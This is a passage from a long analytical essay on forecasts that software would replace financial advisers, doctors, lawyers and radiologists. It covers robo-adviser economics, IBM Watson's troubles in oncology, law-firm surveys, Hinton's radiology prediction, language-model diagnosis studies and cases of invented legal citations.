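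Low fees made it hard for independent robo-advisers to make a profit. A 0.25 percent fee on the $18.1 billion Betterment managed would have brought in about $45 million a year to pay for engineers, compliance and advertising. Vanguard charged 0.30 percent on $212 billion, or about $636 million a year, and could offer the service to millions of people who already owned its funds. *Robo Advisor Landscape 2022*, an earlier Morningstar review, found that independent services often struggled to reach a profitable size.

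Most of the robo-advisers that survived added human advisers. By January 2025 Morningstar knew of just one that offered no human advice. The usual service was a hybrid, in which software managed the portfolio and the customer could also talk to an adviser. Vanguard gave customers with at least $50,000 access to a pool of certified financial planners for 0.30 percent a year. Betterment charged 0.65 percent for a similar service above $100,000. A telephone adviser who doesn't have to build portfolios can serve many more clients, which helps explain why these services cost less than the traditional 1 percent.

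The price war did not happen. In 2015 Singh described 1 percent as the going rate for advice, and Morningstar gave the same figure ten years later. Most robo-advisers kept or raised their fees between Morningstar's 2023 and 2025 reviews. Nobody can check Kearney's revenue forecast exactly, because it measured losses against what advisers would otherwise have earned, but a loss of $90 billion would have required steep cuts in the standard fee. Clients may still be getting more for the same percentage, since many advisers now include planning work that they once left out or charged for separately.

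### Why there are more human advisers

Employment of personal financial advisers in the United States grew by 44 percent between 2008 and 2025, although the Bureau of Labor Statistics has since sharply cut its outlook for them. Employment may have grown because software made advice cheaper and so brought in new clients, as in the earlier wills example.

Hybrid services fit that explanation, but they are too small to account for much of the growth. If Vanguard had spent the whole $636 million on advisers who cost $200,000 a year each, it could have employed about 3,200 of them, while the occupation grew by nearly 55,000 between 2008 and 2019. Traditional advisers did not cut their standard rate, so lower prices cannot explain the growth in their numbers either.

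Robo-advisers attracted new customers, most of whom human advisers had not been serving. In a report that Regan quoted in 2015, Laura Varas of the research firm Hearts & Wallets said that advisers had mostly "happily ignored" young and middle-aged investors while concentrating on baby boomers. That would explain why robo-advisers took so little business from human advisers.

The retirement of the baby boomers better explains the growth in the number of advisers. The oldest boomers turned 65 in 2011, and retirees have to decide how fast to spend their savings, when to claim a state pension and which account to draw on first. But the number of advisers had grown even faster in the decade to 2009, so retirement cannot explain all of the growth.

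Rising share prices probably mattered too, because advisers charge a percentage of the assets they manage. A client with $500,000 pays $5,000 a year at 1 percent. If rising prices double the account, the fee becomes $10,000 for much the same work. Higher fees across many clients can pay for a lot of new staff, even if a firm gains no clients. InvestmentNews' *RIA industry hits record highs across the board in 2025* (2026) reports that the assets of American investment advisory firms grew by 22 percent in 2025.

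There is also good evidence that advisers now sell services other than portfolios. Morningstar found that they add the most value by helping with insurance, inheritance, tax and shares received from an employer. Many no longer build portfolios themselves, but use ready-made ones from BlackRock and other firms. Close to $1 trillion was invested in these by June 2026, which is of the same order as the total held by robo-advisers (Shaw, 2026, *Advisors' reliance on model portfolios nears the $1T mark, Morningstar finds*). Howard Kramer, an adviser in Florida, told InvestmentNews in 2015, "It’s not robo advice — it’s robo management", distinguishing financial advice from managing a portfolio.

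Matthias Memminger of the consulting firm Bain gave a simpler reason for the robo-advisers' disappointing totals: very few people are willing to trust an algorithm. That seems overstated, since millions of Americans keep retirement savings in target-date funds, which move from stocks to bonds by formula as the owner ages. But employers often choose these funds as the default, so savers don't have to decide whether to trust the formula, whereas a robo-adviser has to persuade each customer to open an account and move money into it. The Globe and Mail's article also noted that the young people the services targeted did not have much to invest.

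### Asking a chatbot about money

General AI assistants compete with human advisers in work that portfolio algorithms could not do, such as discussing whether to pay off a mortgage early or what happens to stock options after a resignation. Users can describe their family's circumstances in ordinary words. The extra services that protected human advisers from robo-advisers therefore protect them less against these assistants.

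So far there is more evidence about what people ask and whom they trust than about where they move their money. *AI financial advice lifts demand for human advisors, says Vanguard* (Almazora, 2026) reports that investors are increasingly taking financial questions to chatbots, and that this seems to make human advisers more valuable to them. Investors still trusted human advisers more. However, Vanguard sells human advice, so it has an interest in that conclusion, and trust can change quickly as the models improve. A more convincing test would follow chatbot users and similar non-users for several years and compare how many in each group hire or leave an adviser.

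The same companies are building an alternative to robo-advisers. By October 2026, Schwab and the online broker Robinhood were introducing AI agents and assistants. An assistant inside a brokerage has access to the customer's holdings, so it doesn't have to rely on a short questionnaire as robo-advisers did.

American law treats these products differently depending on who offers them. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers anyone whose business is advising others about securities for pay. In 2017 guidance, the Securities and Exchange Commission confirmed that robo-advisers registered under the act owe their clients the same duties as human advisers, including a duty to act in the client's best interest. A registered firm still owes those duties when it uses a language model.

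It is less clear whether the maker of a general chatbot must register as an investment adviser. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) the Supreme Court held that the publisher of an impersonal investment newsletter did not have to. A chatbot's answer about one person's savings is not impersonal, but its maker sells a subscription to a general tool, and Congress did not have such a product in mind when it wrote the 1940 act. The EU's securities regulator warned retail investors in March 2025 about relying on AI tools for investment decisions. Someone who acts on a general chatbot's answer and later has a complaint may find that nobody owed them the legal duties that a robo-adviser, as a registered firm, owes its customers.

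## IBM Watson and machine advice in medicine and law

IBM's Watson looked far more flexible than a robo-adviser because it could answer questions in ordinary English on almost any subject. In February 2011 it beat the champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* before 15 million viewers, according to IEEE Spectrum's *IBM's Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday*. The next day IBM advertised that it was already exploring uses in health care, finance, law and academia, as Lohr recalled in *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson* (2021).

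### How Watson chose an answer

A search engine takes a few keywords and leaves the user to read the documents. Boloker (2011), in *Building Watson*, a set of IBM slides, shows how Watson went further:

1. It generated candidate answers by analysing the clue and searching a stored library of reference works and other texts.
2. It gathered evidence for each candidate. Many small programs each gave a score, for example for whether the dates fitted.
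3. It ranked the candidates by confidence, using a statistical model that engineers had fitted to old clues with known answers. Watson pressed the buzzer only if its confidence in the top answer was high enough.

Take the clue "Russia sold this territory to the United States in 1867", and suppose there are only three scores, for the right type of answer (T), a matching date (D) and support in the stored texts (S). An invented model might combine them as

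f = −4 + T + 3D + 4S

and convert f into a probability with the same formula that Frey and Osborne's classifier used.

| Candidate | T | D | S | f | Confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 97 |
| Siberia | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | −1.4 | 20 |
| Louisiana | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | −1.8 | 14 |

Diagnosis looks similar, with the symptoms as the clue, the possible diseases as the candidate answers, and the evidence in medical journals and the patient's record. In legal research, the candidates would be passages from court judgments. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010), the paper on Watson's design, had named health care and compliance as possible uses before the broadcast.

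Every old quiz clue has one agreed answer, so the engineers could measure which kinds of evidence to trust. Cancer treatment has no agreed answers to check against, because each patient gets one course of treatment and nobody sees how the alternatives would have worked. Lohr reports that the scientist who led the Watson project had warned colleagues at IBM to be careful about what they promised.

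### Khosla's 80 percent and IBM's claims

Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and co-founder of Sun Microsystems, made the boldest forecast about doctors in a speech in San Francisco in August 2012. A primary care doctor in the audience described the speech in *Vinod Khosla* (Liu, 2012), which ran under a headline saying that technology would replace 80 percent of doctors. In his own article that December, *Replacing 80% of what doctors do?* (Khosla, 2012), Khosla wrote about tasks, arguing that computers could take over much of diagnosis and treatment and do it better than the average doctor. According to the summary on his firm's website, data-driven healthcare "won't replace physicians entirely" (Khosla, *Technology Will Replace 80-Percent of What Doctors Do*).

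The forecast is hard to judge because Citeline's *Machines Can Replace 80% Of What Doctors Do* gives the deadline only as "in the near future", and 80 percent could refer to hours, visits or decisions. If read as a forecast about employment, it was wrong for at least the rest of that decade. American Medical Association figures reproduced in Handel's article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics imply that the number of doctors treating patients rose from about 795,000 in 2012 to 870,000 in 2019.

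Much of Khosla's evidence concerned doctors' faults. He pointed out that hardly any doctor could read the latest 5,000 articles on heart disease. He also described a 2005 trial in Miami that randomly assigned 82 intensive care patients to get fever-reducing drugs either at 101.3°F, the usual practice, or only at 104°F. Seven patients died in the first group and one in the second. The trial was small, but it suggests that doctors sometimes act from habit. A program trained on doctors' past prescriptions would have learned the same habit, so the trial does not suggest that software would do better.

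IBM and its partners made claims about what Watson could already do. In June 2013 Martin Kohn, a chief medical scientist at IBM, told CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, that a patient could describe a headache, a swollen knee and a fever in ordinary words and "Watson will understand it". Craig Thompson, the head of Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center in New York, said Watson was already as good as the hospital's fellows, who are doctors in specialist training. But he also said it did not fully understand family trees, so his staff had to teach it that a father's lung cancer was not the patient's.

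Thompson also found it hard to imagine that, a decade later, most physicians would not be using "some form of this technology" to check for alternatives they had missed. In surveys by the American Medical Association, 38 percent of doctors reported using some kind of AI in 2023 and 66 percent in 2024. If any use of AI counts, his forecast was about a year early. But the most common use was paperwork, rather than the checking he had described.

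IBM did not forecast that Watson would replace doctors. In a post on IBM's blog, the deputy chief health officer of its Watson Health division called the system "a complement to an oncologist, not a replacement".

### What happened in the cancer hospitals

MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, one of IBM's first medical partners, wanted to build an adviser that would read patients' records and suggest treatments. The hospital paid IBM about $39 million and the consultants PwC about $23 million, according to *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum*, which quotes the University of Texas audit. By September 2016 no doctor was using the system to treat patients, and IBM had ended its support. Some of the trouble was managerial, and The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin's abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn't follow standard procedures* (2017) reports that the hospital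 had skirted procurement rules.

Lynda Chin, who led the project, also described technical obstacles in *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT that appears in Scientific American. Medical records were full of abbreviations, errors and personal shorthand, and teaching a machine to read them was "a lot harder than anyone thought". There were also too few patients to learn from. Even 10,000 people with lung cancer make a small sample once researchers divide them by stage, genetics and earlier treatment.

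IBM's commercial product, Watson for Oncology, avoided that second problem by copying experts. A couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering specified which treatments they would choose for patients with particular characteristics. The software then marked each option green (recommended), orange (for consideration) or red (not recommended) and added relevant articles. Its advice therefore came from the New York doctors' preferences, not from its own analysis of medical literature or from data on which patients survived. After nearly six years, it covered seven types of cancer. Hospitals paid $200 to $1,000 per patient for Watson products, and by 2017 more than 50 had agreements to use this one.

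Most studies of Watson for Oncology measured how often it agreed with local doctors. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine studies from China, India and South Korea. Seven of these, with 1,738 patients, gave full details of how Watson rated the treatments local specialists chose.

| Watson's rating of the specialists' choice | Share of patients (%) |
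|---|---|
| Recommended | 55.2 |
| For consideration | 28.9 |
| Not recommended | 9.6 |
| Not among its options | 6.3 |

Watson's agreement rate was either 84 or 55 percent, depending on whether "for consideration" counts as agreement. IBM's marketing used flattering examples, such as 96 percent for lung cancer at a hospital in Bangalore (IBM). Across the studies Zhou and colleagues analysed, agreement on the more generous measure was 80 percent for lung cancer, 89 percent for breast cancer and 58 percent for stomach cancer. A Danish hospital found agreement of about 33 percent and decided not to buy the system. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a 2026 review, found rates from 23 to 96 percent across 26 studies.

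None of these figures measures how good Watson's advice was. When Watson and the local team disagreed, either could have been right, and only a comparison of patient outcomes could have shown which. High agreement mostly meant that local doctors made the same choices as their colleagues in New York. Watson's advice could still help a hospital without specialists, but a hospital with its own cancer team had little reason to pay for it.

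In 2018 STAT reported that internal IBM documents described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" by Watson (Morris, *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*, 2018). In one, Watson suggested treating a severely bleeding patient with a drug that can cause fatal bleeding (Nextgov, *IBM Watson AI Recommended Unsafe Cancer Treatments*, 2018). No harm to patients was reported. The documents attributed the errors to training on a few hypothetical cases instead of real patient data (Becker's Hospital Review, *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, STAT report finds*).

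MM+M, a medical marketing magazine, later reported that by 2018 more than a dozen partners and clients had dropped or cut back their cancer projects with Watson. Watson Health as a whole had nearly $1 billion in annual revenue but made no profit. In 2022 IBM sold Watson Health's data and software to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed the business Merative.

### What law firm leaders expected

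In April and May 2011, the consultancy Altman Weil asked leaders of American law firms with 50 or more lawyers, as part of its annual survey, whether they could "envision a legal 'Watson' replacing any timekeepers in your law firm" over the following 5 to 10 years. Timekeepers are staff whose hours the firm bills to clients. *2011 Law Firms in Transition* (2011) reports that 240 of 805 firms took part. Judging by the percentages, probably only about 200 answered this question.

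Altman Weil repeated the question in March and April 2015, using the phrase "a law-focused 'Watson'" and a list of job types. Of 797 firms, 320 took part (Altman Weil's *Law Firms in Transition 2015* (2015)). Respondents could choose more than one answer. The 2015 answers below come from Slaw's *Law Firms [Slowly] in Transition* (2015).

| Answer | 2011 (%) | 2015 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Paralegals | 35.0 | 47.0 |
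| First-year associates | 23.0 | 35.0 |
| Second- and third-year associates | 14.0 | 19.2 |
| Fourth- to sixth-year associates | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| Service partners | 8.5 | 13.5 |
| Yes, but not in 5–10 years | 4.5 | 38.0 |
| Computers will never replace human practitioners | 46.0 | 20.3 |

News coverage stressed the rise for first-year associates (newly qualified lawyers), but the answer that grew most was that the change would come later. The share who said "never" fell by more than half, though many leaders who now took the idea seriously expected it to happen later than the period they were planning for.

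The question was also vague, because someone who thought replacement had a 10 percent chance could honestly say they could envision it. Slaw's columnist objected that the question implied a machine taking over a whole job, and thought it more useful to ask whether software would displace a significant part of lawyers' work.

The period covered by the 2011 answers ended in 2021, and the period covered by the 2015 answers ended in 2025. No Watson-like system had replaced first-year associates by then. The largest firms hired considerably more graduates from the class of 2022 than from the class of 2015, although some hired fewer summer trainees in the next two years, when corporate deals were scarce. The standard starting salary at big firms rose faster than inflation, from $160,000 in 2015 to $225,000 by the end of 2023, which would be unlikely if demand for beginners had been falling. The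 National Association for Law Placement, which tracks graduates' jobs, found that about 87 percent of the class of 2015 and 93 percent of the class of 2024 had jobs ten months after graduating. The number of paralegals also rose.

In 2015, about 60 percent of firm leaders also expected first-year classes to keep shrinking, according to The Global Legal Post, but that forecast failed at the largest firms. Bill Voge, then chair of Latham & Watkins, disagreed with it in ABA Journal's *Will newbie associates be replaced by Watson?*, because first-year associates "are the future partners of our firm". A firm that hires beginners partly to train them still has a reason to hire when software does some of their work. That reason held until 2025, but it would weaken if firms needed fewer partners.

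### ROSS and the Westlaw headnotes

Ross Intelligence's ROSS was the best-known attempt to build a legal version of Watson. The global firm Dentons said in August 2015 that it was helping to train ROSS in American bankruptcy law. ROSS was a search tool, although it was advertised as a "Super Intelligent Attorney". A lawyer typed a question, the program returned relevant passages from court judgments, and the lawyer had to work out what they meant for the client.

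To train a later version, Ross bought thousands of memos from a contractor, each with a legal question and both good and bad answers. The contractor's staff had based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of points of law in Westlaw, a research service owned by Thomson Reuters. Thomson Reuters sued in May 2020. Ross shut down in January 2021, saying it could not afford the case. In February 2025 a federal judge ruled that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and rejected its fair use defence. In June 2025 an appeals court agreed to review the ruling.

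The failure of Ross is therefore weak evidence about whether machines can do legal research. It is better evidence that ownership of the training material mattered. Lawyers had written and sorted the summaries for decades, and the company that owned them competed with Ross.

### Hinton and the radiologists

The forecast about experts that has been most clearly tested came just after this period, in November 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of large neural networks), told a Toronto audience that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Handel notes that an article in a leading radiology journal went further, with a warning that "in a few years there may be no specialty called radiology".

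Hinton's forecast about radiologists is among the easiest forecasts about professional work to check. Radiologists work mainly with digital images, Hinton knew the technology as well as anyone, and the ten-year period he gave for it ended in November 2026.

The American Medical Association counted 28,444 radiologists treating patients in 2000, 36,493 in 2016 and 37,068 in 2019. Growth slowed from about 2 percent a year before 2013 to 0.2 percent a year afterwards, but the slowdown began before hospitals could buy deep-learning products, so these can hardly have caused it. The Neiman Health Policy Institute, a radiology research group, used Medicare records to count 37,482 radiologists in 2023. It projected about 47,000 by 2055 even if the number of training places stayed the same. In 2025 American radiology programmes offered a record number of training places.

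This is partly because reading images takes up less of a radiologist's job than outsiders assume. In a study of three Vancouver hospitals, radiologists spent about 36 percent of their time reading images and the rest on procedures, teaching, supervision and talking to other doctors. If software halved the reading time, each radiologist could handle about 22 percent more work. But if demand for scans grew by 3 percent a year, hospitals would need as many radiologists as before within seven years. Handel adds that an ageing population, insurers' payment rules and retirements also strongly affect the number of radiologists.

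Hinton told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Numerous studies cited by Handel support the narrower claim, finding that software matched or beat radiologists at interpreting images. The advice was still bad, because American radiologists train for at least five years after medical school, and a student who followed it in 2016 would have missed a shortage in a very well-paid specialty.

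### Diagnosis by language model

Machines eventually became better than generalist doctors at diagnosing difficult cases, at least in tests. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system it announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system uses language models to simulate a panel of doctors discussing a case. It starts with limited information, asks questions, orders tests and revises its assessment before giving a final diagnosis.

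Microsoft's AI diagnostic system scored 83% on a benchmark of 304 complex cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026).

| Cases | MAI-DxO (%) | Doctors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard, doctors using textbooks and online references | 83 | 36 |
| Very hard, doctors without them | 83 | 22 |
| More typical emergency cases | 80 | 47 |

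Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reported that the system was more than twice as accurate as the doctors. The comparison on the hard cases is somewhat unfair to the doctors, since a generalist would normally send such patients to a specialist, and Microsoft did not test teams of specialists. The gap was still 33 points on the emergency cases, which partly answers that objection. The study did not test treatment or show whether patients would recover better.

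Tests on real cases support the same conclusion. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises another *Science* study, in which OpenAI's 2024 model o1 beat doctors on tasks that included real emergency cases. allenlimd's critique of that study, *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, objects to its most-quoted result, in which the model scored 89 percent and doctors 34 percent on choosing how to manage a patient. The marking scheme gave points for each correct item without deducting any for unnecessary tests, so a model could score well by listing everything. The critic thinks more highly of a direct comparison at emergency triage, where the model scored 67 percent and two senior doctors scored 50 to 55 percent.

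Khosla's claim that computers would diagnose better than the average doctor came true in tests about 14 years after he made it. His 80 percent figure is still unproven because these studies leave out most of what doctors do. He was also partly lucky, since he had expected the gains to come from sensors and data analysis. MAI-DxO weighs possible diseases against evidence, much as Watson weighed candidate answers. But doctors had to enter their preferences into Watson for Oncology one cancer at a time, while language models learn mostly from general text. Yesil (2026), in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases*, observes that the underlying models accounted for most of the performance of Microsoft's system, so medical ability should rise as general models improve.

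Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors who see the same patients. As of October, Microsoft had not given a start date. Watson's troubles began when it moved from quiz clues to hospital records, so the Boston results will be better evidence than another high score on simulated cases.

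## Forecasts that professional judgement would resist automation

Unlike Khosla and Hinton, some economists forecast that machines would not take over expert work. They reasoned that computers need instructions, and that nobody can write down rules for much of what professionals do.

### The left turn and Polanyi's paradox

Frank Levy and Richard Murnane thought that computers could harm workers. The first chapter of their 2004 book *The New Division of Labor* tells of a repairman who blamed a missing address on a call centre in Costa Rica, when speech-recognition software had actually taken the order. Levy thought that technology was causing more dislocation in the American economy than foreign trade, according to MIT News. In *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands*, a paper adapted from the book, Levy and Murnane wrote that computers and globalisation were replacing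 workers in similar occupations.

Self-driving cars still had trouble with Levy and Murnane's example, the left turn across traffic, years after Google's announcement of such cars in 2010, six years after the book, seemed to refute it. In August 2018 Robohub (2018) reported that people in Chandler, Arizona, were losing patience with the vans of Waymo, Google's former car project, partly because they hesitated so long at an unprotected left turn near the company's office. In Popular Science's *Left turns are hard for self-driving cars and people alike*, the Waymo engineer Nathaniel Fairfield called such turns "one of the trickiest things you can do in driving". Waymo opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, 16 years after the book.

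Levy and Murnane were probably right that nobody could write down all the rules for a left turn, but they were wrong to infer that a computer could not make one. Engineers got computers to do it partly by letting software learn from examples.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi had put the underlying idea in a phrase in 1966: "we can know more than we can tell". The MIT economist David Autor named it Polanyi's paradox in a 2014 conference paper and used it to explain why automation had left so many jobs in place. (A commentator at IEET, a technology think tank, disliked the name, because nothing about the idea is contradictory. It is a limit on what programmers can easily automate.)

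Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, used chairs to illustrate why it is hard to program a computer to do what people cannot explain. A child can tell which objects are chairs but cannot explain how. If an engineer programs a computer to look for legs, arms, a seat and a back, it will reject chairs without arms. If the engineer then makes arms and backs optional, it will accept small tables.

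Autor described two ways around the problem. The first is for engineers to simplify the surroundings until the task needs no tacit knowledge. Google's cars of the time compared what their sensors detected with carefully prepared maps and needed a human driver when they met an unexpected detour, so Autor likened them to a train on invisible tracks. The second way is to use machine learning, which infers the unstated rule from labelled examples. Autor reported that some researchers expected machine learning to match or exceed people as computing power and data grew, while others thought it would be right on average but miss the most important exceptions. He called the existing systems prototypes.

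He predicted more firmly that many middle-skill jobs would last for decades, because employers could not hand the technical tasks to machines and leave the rest to low-skilled workers without a substantial drop in quality. The number of American paralegals, who combine routine tasks with dealing with people, rose by 18 percent between 2018 and 2025. That fits the prediction, though one occupation over seven years is a weak test.

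Lawyers have tried both of Autor's methods. Remus and Levy describe a software developer's plan for "auditable contracts", written in English simple enough for a computer to parse, and an online dispute system that can automatically refund a low-risk customer if the sum is under ten dollars. Both examples use the method of simplifying the computer's surroundings. Language models use the other method, machine learning, and they learned from text that had not been simplified for them.

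### What lawyers billed for

Remus and Levy dated the first draft of *Can Robots Be Lawyers?* 30 December 2015. They had spent 18 months interviewing computer scientists, software developers and lawyers. Unlike earlier forecasters, they also had a record of how lawyers spend their time.

The billing records came from Sky Analytics, which checks law firms' bills for corporate clients. They covered 2012 to early 2015, and the invoices for 2014 alone totaled $2.31 billion. Each entry carried one of 114 task codes, which Remus and Levy grouped into 13 kinds of work. They judged whether software would have a strong, moderate or light effect on each kind over roughly the next decade, and assigned a percentage to each level.

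The percentages were rough. The assumed saving of 85 percent for document review was deliberately high, to avoid underestimating the effect. The 19 percent for moderate effects came from a study of a large bank that had computerised part of its processing, and the 5 percent for light effects came from a study of electronic medical records. The table applies these percentages to the hours billed by firms with more than 1,000 lawyers.

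| Expected effect | Work | Share of hours (%) | Assumed saving (%) | Hours saved (% of all hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Document review | 4.1 | 85 | 3.5 |
| Moderate | Legal analysis and strategy | 28.5 | 19 | 5.4 |
| Moderate | Drafting documents, case management, due diligence, legal research | 11.2 | 19 | 2.1 |
| Light | Court work, legal writing, advising clients, investigating facts, negotiation and other tasks | 56.0 | 5 | 2.8 |

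These add up to 13.8 percent. Remus and Levy reported 13 percent, perhaps because they used only the 2014 hours. The largest saving comes from legal analysis, where a modest percentage applies to many hours, rather than from document review, which had made headlines.

Law firms are slow to buy technology, so Remus and Levy spread the loss over five years. The loss came to 2.5 percent a year, assuming clients' demand for legal work stayed the same. Levy told the journalist Pat Murphy that about 2 percent a year was realistic.

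The invoices leave out solo practitioners, who made up about 40 percent of American lawyers and competed more directly with online templates, and contract lawyers, who did much of the document review. Software might have affected these two groups more than the lawyers who were included. Lawyers also have some discretion over how they describe their time. Legal research accounts for only 0.5 percent of the hours, which is hard to believe. One interviewee explained that clients dislike paying for it, so firms may bill it under another heading.

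### What losing a 4 percent task does to employment

If software took over all the document review at a firm with 1,000 lawyers whose hours are divided as in the table, the firm would need 959 lawyers to meet the same demand from clients. Demand would have to rise by 4.3 percent to keep all 1,000 busy.

Levy had this kind of calculation in mind when he told the New York Times that people wrongly assume "the rest of the job is toast" once a machine can do one piece of the work. Harvard Medical School reproduced the remark.

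Beginners could still lose a large share of their posts. Lawyers in their first two years billed 18 percent of the hours, so they can be counted as 180 of the 1,000 posts. If the firm makes the whole cut by recruiting fewer graduates, 41 of those 180 posts, or 23 percent, disappear.

Remus and Levy doubted that software would hurt juniors most. In the invoices they studied, beginners spent only 8.5 percent of their time on document review, and a larger share than partners did on investigating facts, which requires talking to people. But the invoices don't show whom a firm would stop hiring once it had less work. Partners rarely resign because they save time on analysis, so the firm might hire fewer juniors instead.

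### The employment claim

Remus and Levy concluded that "predictions of imminent and widespread displacement of lawyers are premature", as quoted in Legal Futures' *Robot takeover of lawyers’ work*. They were right, since the number of American lawyers grew over the ten years after the draft.

The 13 percent figure assumed constant demand, so it was not a forecast of headcount. Read as one, it would have implied a large fall by about 2021. The claim that did come true was fairly safe. Someone who knew nothing about software could have done as well by assuming that the profession would stay about the same size, so the outcome is little evidence of whether Remus and Levy understood the technology.

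### Legal writing, research and analysis

Remus and Levy's claims about particular tasks are a better test of that. They thought legal writing very hard to automate, because lawyers can use the same precedent to support opposing positions and a good argument may borrow a concept from another area of law. They considered this use of precedent "currently impossible" for a computer to model. In September 2015 Levy said that machine learning was much worse at writing legal memos than at searching documents, because a memo may need new arguments to persuade (Future of Work Hub's *The Future of Work 2015*). Frey and Osborne had taken the opposite view of legal writing two years earlier.

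Remus and Levy mostly wrote about what computers could do "currently", and they admitted that their method might underestimate radical innovation. They also said that anyone predicting such innovation had some responsibility to explain their reasoning. This was reasonable in 2015, when few people could have described how a program would learn to write a brief. But Remus and Levy said their analysis covered roughly the next decade, so it is fair to check these claims against the systems of 2025.

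The strongest evidence on drafting is a randomised trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz and colleagues, 2025). It gave 127 law students six tasks of the kind junior lawyers do, including memos. Each student did some of the work without AI, some with OpenAI's o1-preview and some with Vincent AI, a legal product that looks up sources before it answers. Both systems made students more productive on five of the six tasks. The statistically significant gains were 34 to 140 percent with o1-preview and 38 to 115 percent with Vincent AI. Using o1-preview also deepened the students' analysis, the quality that Levy had thought hardest to automate, but it introduced some invented material. Work done with Vincent AI contained about as much invented material as work done without AI.

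The trial measured people using software, whereas Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems, compared software directly with lawyers. In February 2025 it reported that the legal assistant Harvey scored 94.8 percent on questions about documents supplied to it, against 70.1 percent for the lawyers. The lawyers did better at marking up contracts, scoring 79.7 percent against 65.0 percent for the best system. In a second comparison that October, on legal research, three specialised products and ChatGPT scored between 74 and 78 percent overall, while the lawyers scored 69 percent.

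Law exams test analysis more directly, since students have to apply conflicting rules to unfamiliar facts. In 2025 professors at the University of Maryland gave OpenAI's o3 grades from B to A+ on eight of their final exams. Unlike an exam question, however, a client may leave out an important fact.

For a later paper, *Silicon Formalism*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a case that other researchers had given to American federal judges. GPT-5 reached the legally required outcome every time, while the judges did so about half the time. Whether this makes GPT-5 better at judging depends on why the judges departed from the rule. Some may have made mistakes, and others may have thought the rule would produce an unjust result.

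In early 2026, AI models' scores depended heavily on the kind of work tested. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2 percent on BigLaw Bench, which the company behind Harvey built from law firm tasks. The data company Mercor set longer assignments in corporate law, banking and consulting, in which an AI agent had to find the right files among many and finish the job. In January the best model completed 24 percent of these at the first attempt, and a few weeks later Opus 4.6 completed almost 30 percent. Developers have released much stronger models since, so both results understate what AI could do by the end of 2026.

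Remus and Levy described the software of 2015 accurately, but by 2025 software could write a competent memo, so their claim about legal writing no longer held.

Their doubts about automating work with people have held up better, mainly because nobody has tested them properly. Their examples were a lawyer who spends hours winning a criminal defendant's trust, or who reads a witness's face to decide what to ask next. None of the tests above involved anything like that. Polanyi's paradox may help to explain the difference. Lawyers cannot state the rules for a good brief, but software can learn from the enormous number of briefs and judgments that courts have kept. It has much less material on how to calm a frightened client, because hardly anyone has recorded how lawyers do it.

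### Invented cases in court filings

Language models can also invent legal citations, a problem that the sceptics had not described. A citation has a regular form, with two names, a volume, a series of reports and a page number, so a model can easily produce one for a case that does not exist. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. When the court asked for copies of the decisions, they supplied text that ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

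Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a worldwide database of court decisions about invented material of this kind. It grew by roughly four entries a day, from more than 700 in December 2025 to about 1,200 by April 2026. Many of the filings in these cases came from people representing themselves.

Penalties for lawyers who file false citations have grown. In May 2025 two law firms had to pay about $31,000 in a Californian insurance case. A retired judge handling a dispute over evidence had found their brief persuasive, looked up the cases it cited and discovered that some did not exist. That July a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers at a large firm from a case and publicly reprimanded them. Sanctions and costs in a dispute over an Oregon winery later came to about $110,000. England's High Court warned in June 2025 that lawyers who put false citations before a court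 could face contempt proceedings.

These numbers do not measure how often AI makes mistakes. American courts receive millions of filings a year, and nobody counts those in which a lawyer used AI and every citation was correct. Even if models became more reliable, the database would keep growing as long as more people used them or opponents checked citations more carefully.

Remus and Levy foresaw part of this. They warned that computers could introduce new kinds of error because they do tasks differently from people, and that few lawyers knew enough to supervise the technology properly. But they expected software to be unable to write a persuasive argument, and in the Californian case it wrote one that almost persuaded a judge. Checking whether a case exists takes a minute or two in a legal database, and software can do that too. The false citations are therefore weak evidence that software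 cannot make legal arguments, and better evidence that clients and courts will want a person to be accountable for the result.

### Did the sceptics have the right reason?

Remus and Levy's explanation, that lawyers wrote memos and analysed unfamiliar problems because software could not, was a good one until about 2022. It is a much weaker explanation of why there were still as many lawyers in 2025, when software could do a good deal of both.

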